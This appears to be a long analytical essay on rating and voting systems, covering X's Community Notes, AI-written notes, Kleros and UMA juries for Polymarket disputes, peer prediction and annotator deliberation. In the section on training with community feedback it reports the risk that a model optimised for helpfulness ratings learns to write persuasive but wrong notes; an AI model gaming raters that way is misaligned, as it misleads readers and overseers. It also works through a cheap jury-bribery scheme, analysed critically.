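Some of the removals may have been right. A small early group can miss a mistake that a larger audience spots, so there is good reason to keep counting ratings after publication. But a larger audience also contains more people with a stake in the post. The study's data predate X's newest defences, so the current rate could be different.

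### Rewarding raters for agreeing with the outcome

In September 2022, X began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched the eventual result. New contributors need a high enough score before they can write notes. This scoring rewards careful judgment if the result is correct, but it also rewards guessing how others will rate.

Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between political alignment and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

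The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity. It could also mean that people had learned to judge notes more fairly, which is what X wanted. The shift may also reflect Elon Musk's takeover of the company in October 2022 or the program's opening to many more users soon afterward. Long-standing contributors shifted more than newcomers, which fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

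They propose judging raters by their consistency instead. Their method predicts each rating from the note's quality, the rater's leniency and how well the note's viewpoint matches the rater's. It then measures how much the rater's ratings vary around those predictions, and gives steadier raters more weight. Weight is inversely proportional to the square of the typical error, so a person whose ratings typically differ from the predictions by 0.1 gets nine times the weight of someone whose ratings differ by 0.3. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority can still have a large influence if the disagreement follows a stable pattern.

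This method predicted unseen ratings better than X's existing one, but predictable raters are not necessarily right. A partisan who approves of everything from one side and rejects everything from the other would be very predictable, and the method could give their ratings more weight for that reason. The method avoids penalizing informative dissenters but does not fully solve the problem of identifying them.

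An AI developer that controls the quality of feedback by dropping raters who disagree with the majority gives the remaining raters a reason to conform. The developer may then mistake their conformity for reliability.

### Notes written by AI and judged by people

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI systems that propose notes, but people still do all the rating. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of the first seven months by the think tank R Street, found that X displayed 18.0% of the AI-written notes and 8.9% of the human-written ones. On political subjects, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%.

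However, the two groups had different tasks. AI writers chose from posts that users had flagged and could submit notes only on those they classified as misleading. Human writers could write notes on any post, and 17.6% of their notes argued that the post was not misleading.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes that their AI writer produced in three months with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, the opposite of R Street's result. The AI notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes, so the penalty for few ratings affected them more.

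Individual ratings were more favourable to the AI notes. On the scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored them about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the researchers counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score, at 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes.

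AI writing began as an experiment but has since become a large part of the system. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 X's own AI writer produced 52% of all displayed notes while using only 22% of the ratings. The AI writer drafts notes with two versions of X's language model Grok, one trained further on Community Notes data. Other models discard weak drafts, and a separate model monitors incoming ratings and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI.

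Under this arrangement, people still make the final decision, but they now choose largely among texts that a company's software has selected as likely to win approval. If the software misses a subject, raters can't fix this unless someone writes a note, and human writers may lose interest as AI takes over more of the work.

### Training a model on community ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed also using the ratings to train AI writers, a method it called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various kinds of people would rate a draft. The bridging formula would turn those predictions into a helpfulness score, and training would make high-scoring drafts more likely.

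This differs from ordinary RLHF in what the reward measures. Suppose 60% of raters belong to one political camp and 40% to the other. Draft A would get 95% approval from the larger camp and 10% from the smaller one, while draft B would get 60% from both. Draft A wins on overall approval, by 61% to 60%. If the camps sit equally far from the centre of the viewpoint scale, the bridging formula (leaving out its penalties) scores A at 52.5%, halfway between 95% and 10%, and B at 60%. B wins because the formula doesn't weight the camps by size.

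Other procedures also favour compromise, including the Borda rule in some circumstances and public consultations that rank statements by agreement across groups. Bridging adds a way to infer the groups from people's ratings, without asking anyone about their politics.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also describes "reinforcement learning from community feedback", but its training signal comes from citation counts rather than bridging. This rewards a strong reception by the scientific community, whether or not its factions agree. X uses Community Notes data to further train Grok, but that alone doesn't show that it uses the bridging reward Li and colleagues proposed.

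The proposal describes two main dangers. A model trained to earn helpful ratings could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, particularly if it becomes better at assembling evidence than raters are at checking it. It could also settle on a bland style that offends nobody. The proposal suggests rewarding some novelty to counter blandness and giving raters AI tools that check sources, though these tools could make the same mistakes as the models that write the notes.

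### Agreement and truth

Agreement between political opponents is evidence of accuracy because opponents tend to make different mistakes. Each side may believe falsehoods that suit it, but these seldom suit the other side. Bridging therefore reduces one kind of shared error that undermines Condorcet's jury theorem. It can't remove an error that both sides make, such as believing a patriotic myth or trusting a respected source that is wrong.

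Agreement across political divides is much stronger evidence that a note is accurate than a lack of agreement is that a note is inaccurate. If 600 of 1,000 proposed notes were accurate, and a system published 15% of the accurate notes and 1% of the others, it would publish 94 notes, 96% of them accurate. But 510 of the 906 unpublished notes would also be accurate. These figures are invented, but they are close to the real publication rate and to the accuracy found for COVID-19 notes. The evidence that Community Notes is accurate and the complaints about what it leaves out can therefore both be right.

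Published notes are therefore likely to be accurate, but the system has also filtered them by whether people object to them. About half of the published notes that de la Fuente and colleagues classified concerned softer subjects such as culture and lifestyle. The researchers suspect that this helps explain why people across the political spectrum trust the system. They also suspect that trust might fall if the system published more notes on divisive claims.

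X can be this cautious because it can leave a post without a note. A chatbot has to answer when someone asks whether the 2020 US election was stolen. If one side dislikes the accurate answer, a bridging reward could favour a vague one. That risk is more tolerable for questions about values, such as what siblings owe one another, where a developer may reasonably want an answer that people with different views can accept. For factual claims, the developer would need a separate check against evidence, weighted heavily enough in training to override the raters' preferences.

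## Kleros and UMA: juries paid to vote with the majority

Community Notes scores contributors on whether their ratings match the outcome, and a good score earns them the right to write notes. Kleros and UMA, two voting systems that run on blockchains (public ledgers that many computers maintain together), apply a similar test with money at stake. Voters deposit cryptocurrency tokens, then earn more if they side with the majority and lose part of the deposit if they don't.

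Kleros hears disputes of many kinds, such as whether a freelancer delivered what a client ordered. The prediction market Polymarket, where people bet on elections, wars and other events, uses UMA to resolve disputes. When bettors disagree about what happened, holders of UMA's token can end up deciding who gets paid.

### Focal points and the payment rule

Taobao rewarded its jurors for any vote, which gave them no financial reason to study the evidence. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022), in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, point out that anonymous jurors who don't care who wins could collect a fixed fee and vote at random. Paying only for correct votes would solve this, but the court has no ground truth to check votes against.

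Kleros and UMA rely on focal points instead. The game theorist Thomas Schelling used this term for solutions that people expect one another to choose when they can't communicate. Many people who have to meet someone in New York tomorrow but can't arrange a place or time will go to Times Square at noon. Kleros's designers expect the fair verdict to be a focal point, with each juror voting for it because the others probably will.

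Suppose a juror gains 5 tokens for matching the majority and loses 10 for missing it. The juror has studied the evidence and believes X, but expects an 80% chance that the majority will say Y. The two possible votes have these expected payoffs:

- Voting Y: 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = +2
- Voting X: 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −7

An honest vote therefore costs the juror nine tokens on average. Larger rewards or penalties wouldn't change the choice, because the better vote is always the one more likely to win, but they do affect who wants to serve. With these payoffs, a juror needs at least a two-thirds chance of matching the majority to break even, so close cases are unattractive. If the same juror expected an 80% chance that the majority would say X, an honest vote would earn two tokens on average.

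Caragiannis and Schwartzbach also model how hard jurors work. In one of their examples, a juror who makes no effort has a 50% chance of being right, and x units of effort raise that chance to 1 − e^(−x)/2. Let Q be the extra payment a juror can expect from voting for the right side, measured in units of effort. When Q is above 2, a juror who makes the most profitable amount of effort is right with probability 1 − 1/Q, which is 75% if Q is 4 and 87.5% if Q is 8.

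But Q depends on the other jurors. If they all toss coins, the right side is no more likely to win, so Q is zero and effort is wasted. All jurors making no effort is therefore always an equilibrium, meaning that no juror can gain by changing strategy alone. Every equilibrium that probably produces the right verdict also has a mirror image in which jurors vote against their own conclusions and probably produce the wrong one. No payment that depends only on the number of matching votes can rule out this mirror image.

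Jurors in the model can still reach the good equilibrium because they can look at past verdicts. If those verdicts usually match their own conclusions, jurors have reason to expect the same next time. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach find that the correct verdict wins with high probability when most jurors are well informed and the payments are right. A court with a good record can therefore sustain it, though a bad record could persist in the same way.

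### Random juries and growing appeals

*Decentralized justice* (Ast, George and colleagues, 2023), a review written mostly by members of Kleros, gives the example of Alice, who hires Bob to make a promotional video. A program on the blockchain holds her payment. She says the video doesn't meet her specifications and Bob says it does, so the money stays locked until a jury decides.

Anyone can become a juror by depositing Kleros's token, PNK, in a court for a particular type of dispute. Kleros doesn't check jurors' identity or expertise. It draws them at random, with chances proportional to their deposits, and keeps votes hidden until voting ends. All jurors receive a fee if the jury is unanimous, but if it splits, the minority forfeits its fees and deposits to the majority.

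Weighting the draw by deposits protects against fake accounts. There is no reliable way to tell on a blockchain whether ten accounts belong to ten people, but splitting one deposit among ten accounts gives their owner no better chance of selection than keeping it all in one. The weighting also means that richer jurors serve more often.

A losing party can appeal. According to *Accord* (2026), which proposes a rival system, each appeal doubles the panel and adds one more juror, so three jurors become 7, then 15, then 31. The table shows how often a dishonest investor would control a majority of seats, assuming the investor can fill several seats through different accounts, Kleros makes each draw independently, and everyone else votes the other way.

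| Panel | Investor owns 25% of deposits | Investor owns 60% of deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 65% |
| 7 | 7% | 71% |
| 15 | 1.7% | 79% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 87% |

Appeals defend well against an investor with a minority of deposits, but they make victory more certain for one with a majority. The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's jury theorem, with the investor's share of deposits in place of a juror's accuracy. Kleros's last resort against a majority owner is a fork, in which users split off into a separate version of the system.

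Larger panels also make bribery more expensive, but the payment rule allows an unusually cheap kind of bribe. With the payoffs above, a briber could promise each juror 16 tokens for voting Y, payable only if Y loses. A juror who votes Y then gets +5 if Y wins and +6 if it loses, compared with −10 and +5 for voting X. Voting Y pays more either way. If every juror accepts, Y wins and the briber pays nothing.

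This example assumes a fixed reward. Ast and colleagues report that the attack needs a much larger budget when the majority shares the minority's lost deposits, as in Kleros. Jurors would also have to trust the briber to pay.

Kleros had completed more than 1,500 disputes by 2023, far more than its competitors, though Taobao's jury decided hundreds of thousands. Case counts don't measure accuracy. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had studied Kleros's error rate, so it remained a conjecture that its focal point was the truth. Ast and colleagues maintain that honest jurors make money on average, but this holds only if the majority is usually honest and right.

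### Guessing what other jurors will say

In *Guessing Is Not Judging*, the Oxford legal scholars Horst Eidenmueller and Anna-Sophie Hochgürtel argue that Kleros and UMA reward prediction instead of judgment. Jurors who want to make money vote for the outcome they expect other jurors to support, whereas an arbitrator looks for the one that the evidence and the rules best justify. Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel therefore think that courts shouldn't treat these verdicts as arbitral awards, which are enforceable in more than 170 jurisdictions.

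They also doubt that focal points lead jurors to the truth. Parties who could both see an obvious answer would usually settle, so the disputes that reach a jury tend not to have one. When jurors do share an expectation, it may come from a prejudice or a rule of thumb such as splitting the difference, and the result can be stable even though it is wrong.

Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel quote Kleros as saying that the best strategy is to vote for the "honest and fair" outcome. Kleros maintains that even when nothing stands out, some options will seem more likely than others to attract votes, and jurors will choose those. Ast and colleagues add that the system doesn't depend on jurors' morals, because self-interest gives them a reason to be honest.

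The reply explains why jurors might converge, but not why they should converge on the right answer. More disputes probably have a clear answer than the objection assumes, since people also dispute clear cases because somebody has misread the rules or acted too early. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the challenges in its Polymarket data arose because someone had proposed an outcome before the specified time. Jurors can easily expect one another to notice an early proposal. When the evidence is ambiguous, they have more reason to look for hints about how others will vote.

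### How a disputed bet reaches UMA's voters

Polymarket's contracts usually pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. After the event or the deadline, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond. Others then have between two hours and two days to challenge it, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). If nobody does, the outcome stands. If a second proposal is also disputed, UMA holders vote on the question.

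The vote lasts two to four days, during which Polymarket trading continues and voters argue on the chat service Discord. Each deposited token carries one vote. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their deposit to the winners.

Kleros uses deposits to decide who serves, whereas UMA uses them to weight votes. A person with a quarter of UMA's voting tokens has at least a quarter of the votes in every dispute they vote on. If the holders of only 60% of the other tokens vote, that person's share rises to 36%.

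*Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) describes a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March. Trump had told reporters that he and Xi had spoken about the Iran war, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March, a voter with about 10% of the vote announced a "Yes" vote on Discord. The market's odds of "Yes" rose to 96.5%, although there was no new news. Polymarket then stated that credible reports didn't agree that the conversation had taken place. Dozens of voters switched, and "No" won.

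Each statement gave voters a new idea of how the others would vote, but no new information about Trump's telephone calls. Some may have switched because they accepted Polymarket's reading of its own rules, which would be reasonable, but the penalty for voting against the majority encouraged voters to switch whether or not they accepted it.

In one case, Polymarket refunded traders because it thought the voters had got the answer wrong. Kalshi, its main American rival, has its staff decide disputes. Polymarket's newer platform for US customers doesn't use UMA either, but its international platform, which handles most of the company's trading, still uses the token vote. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), an October study of Polymarket prices, describes the same procedure. In December, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported on a market that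 entered its last stage after two challenged proposals.

### Voters who have bet on the outcome

Three news organisations examined UMA's voters in May 2026. Mint reprinted the Wall Street Journal's analysis as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026). *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result.

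A Bloomberg analysis, summarised by Outlook Money, found that nine anonymous wallets had a major role in deciding disputed contracts. It counted nearly 2,000 such contracts in a year. In April 2026, the process settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume, up from 79 six months earlier. One person can own several wallets, so control may be even more concentrated than these figures suggest.

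Devor's analysis for Barron's found conflicts of interest far more often than the Journal did. In a random sample of 50 votes, 36 (72%) included voters with active bets on the market, and all of these voters sided with their bets. The Journal's figure was about 20%, and chance alone can't explain so large a gap. The two analyses covered different periods and may have used different standards for linking a voter to a bet.

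Voting in line with a bet doesn't prove corruption. Someone who thinks Trump spoke to Xi may bet on "Yes" and vote "Yes" for the same honest reason. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes in the sample hadn't changed any outcome. A UMA community group removed a voter known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout defended voting on one's own bets, telling the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point about expertise, since people with money at stake may follow the evidence more closely than those without.

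Polymarket argues that voters lose money if they vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. Whether the penalty is large enough depends on the size of the bet and on the voter's influence. Under the earlier payoffs, a voter who sees an 80% chance that X will win expects to gain two tokens by voting X and lose seven by voting Y. If the voter also holds a bet that pays 1,000 tokens if Y wins, voting Y costs nine tokens more than voting X, but is still profitable if it raises Y's chance of winning by more than 0.9 percentage points. Conflicts of interest are therefore more dangerous when votes are concentrated, because someone with a tenth of the votes can often expect to have that much influence, while someone with a ten-thousandth rarely can.

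UMA's defence against a takeover is that buying enough tokens to control it should cost more than the buyer could gain. All UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million in May 2026, compared with $1 billion in monthly trading. Trading volume overstates the sum at stake, though, because the same contract can change hands many times. More fundamentally, Liu and colleagues point out that the fall in the token's value that should deter an attacker has no fixed relation to the profit from any particular market.

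Polymarket's other reply was that only 0.21% of its markets triggered a vote in the previous 12 months. This is good evidence that most bets settle without trouble, but not that the votes were fair. The figure also gives a tiny market the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of dollars in trading. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a later lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

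### A false verdict on Ukraine's minerals

Polymarket users traded about $7 million in a market on whether Ukraine would accept a minerals deal with the United States by the end of March 2025. Somebody proposed settling the market as "Yes", others challenged the proposal, and UMA's voters approved it. Liu and colleagues treat the result as a plain failure, because public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement existed and that it was too early to settle the market.

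The result is usually explained as manipulation. *Accord* attributes it to a single actor with about 25% of the voting power, who would have had an obvious motive if they had bet on "Yes". But that actor couldn't have won a majority vote alone. If they had 25% of the votes cast, more than a third of the remaining votes must also have gone to "Yes".

Those other voters may have had bets too, or they may have been negligent. A voter who hasn't read the rules but sees a large holder supporting "Yes" can avoid a penalty by voting "Yes" too. Negligence can also help a manipulator, who needs fewer tokens when other voters copy the likely winner. The final count fits both explanations, so to tell them apart an investigator would need to know who held which bets, when each large voter revealed a preference, and whether voters without bets had looked at the evidence.

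Liu and colleagues propose a second stage for such cases. Anyone who thought a vote was wrong could post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the deposits of those who had voted incorrectly. The system would also require enough deposits behind each vote to make manipulation unprofitable. In simulations using past Polymarket and UMA data, with a baseline assumption about the cost of checking evidence, rewards of about $120 or less attracted enough voters for 99% of the markets the system accepted. The plan still depends on a reviewer whom both sides trust, and UMA was designed to avoid that dependence.

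### An unclear question about bitcoin

A different kind of dispute arose over a market on whether Strategy, Michael Saylor's bitcoin-buying company, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The Defiant describes a disagreement over whether a sale in May counted if the company hadn't disclosed it by the end of the month. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), 98.6% of the voting power backed "No".

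The everyday meaning of the question favours "Yes", since a sale takes place when the seller makes it, not when the public hears about it. But the stricter reading, which requires disclosure by the deadline, has a practical purpose, because bettors otherwise can't know when a market is safe to settle. Related markets resolved "Yes", which is hard to reconcile with the stricter reading unless their deadlines came after the disclosure.

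Some traders accused large token holders of exploiting the ambiguity to save their own bets. They may have been right about the motive, but a self-interested vote can still support a defensible reading. The near-unanimous result doesn't prove that "No" was the right reading either, because once voters expect "No" to win, the payment rule gives even those who favour "Yes" a reason to join the majority.

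Ambiguous words have caused even larger disputes. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a disagreement over whether an interim agreement met a requirement for "permanent" peace. In 2025, a market with more than $200 million in trading volume depended on whether Volodymyr Zelensky's dark jacket and trousers counted as a suit. In such cases, a second stage that punished "incorrect" votes would first have to choose a reading, and would then punish voters who preferred another reasonable one.

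Clearer rules would have prevented some of this. Kalshi says it tries to write contracts that cover every possible outcome, but nobody can foresee them all. In 2024, UMA's voters decided that the evidence didn't show that Donald Trump's son Barron had helped launch a cryptocurrency. Lambur defended the decision to DL News, saying that the question was ambiguous and that voters had chosen "the least bad answer". A market could avoid that choice by returning everyone's money when its question turns out to be ambiguous.

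### Language models and UMA's verdicts

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested whether AI models would reach the same verdicts on 259 disputed Polymarket questions that had a final result. Five models searched for information available before the decision and answered each question three times, and the researchers used each model's majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final result in 89.6% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 88.0%, and two versions of GPT-4o in 78.4% and 71.4%.

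These figures measure how often the models matched the market's outcome, even when that outcome was wrong. A model that correctly answered "not yet" on Ukraine's minerals would have been scored as incorrect. The sample may also be easier than it appears, because it includes any market with at least one dispute, while a vote requires two. The typical history the paper gives has one dispute, a new proposal and a settlement, so some of the 259 cases may never have reached UMA's voters. The paper also compares the models with chance instead of with a rule that always picks the most common result.

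The researchers then gave four models only the wording of the rules and asked which markets would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events, not from the wording. But the two are hard to separate, because a word like "suit" can seem clear until somebody wears a jacket that might or might not count as one.

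Kota's study used outcomes that Kalshi had verified, which makes it a better test of accuracy. Three models answered 1,189 questions from the same evidence. Combining their independent answers, weighted by confidence, gave 83.4% accuracy, one percentage point more than the best single model. When the models discussed the questions, accuracy fell to about 76%, partly because some models switched from correct answers to another model's confident wrong ones. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, which limited the benefit of combining them. But all three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. A platform could settle such questions automatically and leave the rest to people.

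### Paying raters to agree

An AI developer could apply the same payment rule to raters, and might see it as simple quality control. In the earlier question about lending money to a brother, 60 of 100 raters prefer the blunt answer. Under this rule, a rater who prefers the longer answer but thinks the blunt one will win can expect to lose money by answering honestly. If 35 of the 40 dissenters switch, the developer sees a split of 95 to 5. The gap between the two answers' scores under the Bradley–Terry formula then grows from about 0.4 to 2.9, so the reward model scores a divisive question as if it were almost settled.

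The rule can also suppress expertise. A nurse may spot a dangerous dose in an answer that looks fine to the other raters. If the nurse expects them to miss the error, the nurse faces the same payoffs as the juror who believes X and expects Y. Reporting the danger would bring a penalty, so the developer would lose the most valuable judgment in the set.

Paying for agreement is easier to defend when raters can easily check the answer, such as whether a summary gives the right date. Each rater can then expect the others to find the truth, as with Polymarket proposals that were made too early. Even then, a developer doesn't have to pay for agreement, because it can mix in questions whose answers it already knows and check raters on those. It has no such answers for contested judgments, and a flat fee doesn't reward effort.

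### Peer prediction

Peer prediction methods try to reward honest answers without ground truth. They still compare a rater's report with other people's, but they set the payments so that a rater earns the most by being honest if the others are honest too. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach contrast this aim with their own model, in which jurors may vote against their opinions as long as the verdict is right.

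One version pays more for agreement on an unusual answer. Suppose raters label chatbot answers "harmful" or "fine", and call 20% of them harmful on average. A rater who finds an answer harmful expects a 40% chance that a second rater will call it harmful. A rater who finds it fine puts that chance at 15%. The method divides the payment for a match by how common the label is, so a match on "harmful" pays 1/0.2, or 5, and a match on "fine" pays 1/0.8, or 1.25.

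| Rater's real opinion | Report | Expected pay at 1 per match | Expected pay with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Harmful | Fine | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Fine | Harmful | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Fine | Fine | 0.85 | 1.06 |

A rater who sees harm does better by hiding it when the payment for matching is flat. Scaling the payment makes telling the truth the best strategy for raters who see harm and for those who don't.

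This method depends on knowing how common each label is among honest raters, and on raters expecting one another to be honest. If everyone agreed to write "harmful" every time, each would earn 5 per answer, far more than honest raters would. A common remedy is to take the rate at which two raters' labels match on the same answer and subtract the rate at which they match on different answers. In this example, honest raters match 76% of the time on the same answer and 68% on different ones, for a score of 0.08. Raters who always write "harmful" score zero, because their labels match every time in both cases.

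The remedy doesn't protect against a shared shortcut. If half the answers are short and all raters label the short ones harmful, they agree 100% of the time when rating the same answer and 50% of the time when rating different ones. Their score is 0.50, more than six times that of the honest raters. The risk is realistic because raters are prone to judge answers by their length.

Another method, the Bayesian truth serum, asks raters for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 40% of raters prefer the longer answer about the loan but the average prediction was 30%, the raters who chose it earn a bonus. The idea is that people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do, so an honest answer is most likely to be more common than the group predicted.

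Both methods therefore assume that a rater's own opinion affects how they expect others to answer. That is plausible when raters check the same text for errors, but less so for members of a religious or political minority who already know how few people share their views. If such a rater expects 20% of others to say "harmful" whatever the rater personally thinks, the scaled payment averages 0.2 × 5 = 1 for "harmful" and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 for the other label, so the rater has no financial reason to prefer the honest answer.

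## Annotators who discuss their disagreements

A nurse who spots a dangerous dose that other raters have missed can't warn them if everyone labels alone. Some projects therefore use deliberation, in which raters who disagree exchange reasons before anyone records a final label. The nurse may then persuade the others, or may give in because they keep disagreeing.

### Sarcastic reviews and places of residence

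Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 paid online workers for two labelling tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, a term with no agreed definition. In the other, they decided whether a sentence expressed a relation between a person and a place, such as "lived in". Official guidelines define these relations, and 25 of the 40 sentences had a known correct label.

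Workers first labelled ten texts alone. The software then formed groups of three, each with one dissenter, and the groups discussed the disputed text in writing under pseudonyms. After two rounds, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". The researchers counted a dispute as settled only if everyone in the group chose the same original label. Some workers dropped out, leaving 308 groups, a third of which were pairs.

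The paper gives no overall settlement rate, but one of its tests allows a rough estimate. In about half of 136 three-person discussions, the group united behind its original majority. The reported statistic implies that this happened in either 63 or 73 of them, so discussion settled at least 46% of these disputes.

On the sentences with known answers, workers who discussed their disputes became significantly more accurate. Workers who only reconsidered their labels did not, and neither did workers who saw how others had voted but couldn't talk to them. This suggests that hearing other workers' reasons helped, not just learning that they were outnumbered. However, the two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 workers, and the accuracy calculation left out labels that workers had changed to "irresolvable", which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

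The improvement across the whole dataset was small. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed about 1,000 labels from the experiment and found that accuracy rose from 47.2% to 48.9%. These figures include some labels that nobody had disputed, which makes the effect look smaller. Workers still did badly, mostly because they saw relations in sentences whose official label was "not expressed". Always answering "not expressed" would have been right 74% of the time.

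### Resolvable and irresolvable disagreements

A disagreement is resolvable if it ends when somebody points out a missed detail or explains the instructions, and irresolvable if it continues after workers have exchanged their reasons. Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers after the discussion why they had disagreed, looking for signs that distinguish the two kinds.

If everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds of settling it were about 89% lower than if nobody did, with other factors held constant. The odds were about 77% lower if everyone blamed a vague definition, and about the same if everyone blamed contradictory evidence. But workers may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it.

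Workers disagreed more often about sarcasm than about places, but their disputes about sarcasm were no harder to settle. Developers may therefore find discussion useful even when a question sounds subjective.

Vague definitions are the easiest of these obstacles to remove. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers tested their instructions on about 50 examples and revised them before five people labelled each item. They argue that the remaining disagreements are real, because all five people gave different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, since five people choosing at random from five labels would all differ less than 4% of the time.

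Argument works best when people can recognise the right answer once someone explains it. An early system, MicroTalk, showed workers a written counterargument from someone who had chosen a different label, but didn't let them reply. *Cicero* (2018) let trained workers argue back and forth. On a word-association task based on the game Codenames, individual accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Few questions about what a chatbot should say have answers this easy to confirm.

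### Discussing labels with a chatbot

Live discussion is awkward to organise. The 2018 experiment took each worker about an hour, spread over four hours, for ten texts. Khadar and colleagues replaced the other workers with a chatbot built on Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model now long out of date. They instructed it to question people's reasoning without adding outside information. Each of 133 people labelled one sentence and one review, discussed both with the chatbot and could then change their labels.

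People changed 24% of their labels on the sentences, compared with 8% in the 2018 data. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%, but this was measured on only 71 labels, and the study had no group that reconsidered their labels without the chatbot.

Almost all of the improvement came from people switching to "not expressed". That was the correct answer for 45 of the 71 labels, so someone who always gave it would have scored 63.4%, one label short of the result after discussion. The chatbot also sometimes wrongly told people that a relation had to be stated outright. It may have raised accuracy partly by pushing people towards the more common answer.

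Confidence rose much more than accuracy. Across both tasks, people were very sure of 58% of their labels before the discussion and 85% after it. Most liked the chatbot, but one found it "very insistent" and another called it "an echo chamber". A developer who treats confidence as a sign of quality could easily overrate labels produced this way.

### Wikibench and the tools that flag vandalism

In *Wikibench*, Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried deliberation among people who were already used to settling arguments together. For a week, 12 Wikipedia editors labelled edits to articles to build a dataset for testing AI tools that flag vandalism. They judged whether each edit damaged the article and whether the person who made it had acted in good faith.

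Each editor recorded an individual label and could mark it as low-confidence. The first label submitted also became the edit's primary label, which was meant to express the consensus. Anyone could change the primary label, and editors who disagreed with it got a message encouraging them to discuss it. Unlike a Wikipedia request for comment, the procedure had no closer to judge what the consensus was.

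Some discussions brought out facts that one person would have missed. An editor saw nothing wrong with adding a photograph of a Southeast Asian coffee product until a participant from Singapore noted that it contained a company logo and so violated copyright. Other discussions exposed gaps in the instructions. Editors who disagreed about whether adding too many links damages an article realised that nobody had defined "damaging". They agreed to compare the article before and after an edit, and to call the edit "not damaging" if it made the article neither better nor worse.

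To check the agreed labels, the researchers took 33 edits that Wikibench and an older system had labeled differently. In the older system, each editor had worked alone. Five other Wikipedia editors discussed these edits without seeing either set of labels, and their conclusions matched Wikibench's labels more often than the older system's. Because these editors also used discussion, the result is better evidence that the procedure gives repeatable answers than that the answers are right. Only 57% of the 757 edits in the finished dataset had labels from two or more people, so the "consensus" label on each of the others was one editor's opinion.

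The researchers used the primary labels to compare two AI tools. ORES, the older one, was trained on editors' explicit judgments, while Revert-Risk, its intended replacement, was trained on which edits other people undid. ORES ranked a damaging edit above a harmless one 84% of the time, compared with 79% for Revert-Risk. Revert-Risk's developers had found that their tool did better than ORES when they used past reverts as the standard.

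The reversal occurs because people undo edits for many reasons. In one case, an editor repeatedly removed vandalism and the vandal kept restoring it. Revert-Risk flagged the editor's repair as damaging, and the vandal did undo it. Anyone who uses reverts as ground truth would count the vandal's revert as a correct judgment that the repair was damaging.

The comparison shows that the choice of ground truth can change which tool looks better, but it does not establish that ORES is better in everyday use. ORES had an advantage because it had learned from answers to the same questions that Wikibench's editors were answering. The sample also contained far more damaging edits than Wikipedia as a whole, as the participants warned in writing.

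### Learning from others or giving in to them

Schaekermann and colleagues argue that their procedure discouraged groupthink, because the original majority prevailed only about half the time. However, they grouped all other outcomes together, including unresolved disputes, so the figure would be the same even if dissenters had won almost none of the discussions.

The researchers had also offered a 50-cent bonus for each dispute in which everyone in the group gave the expert answer. That answer could be "irresolvable", so the bonus didn't simply reward agreement on a label. Still, a worker who held out alone was sure to cost the group its bonus, much as a lone dissenter on Kleros loses money.

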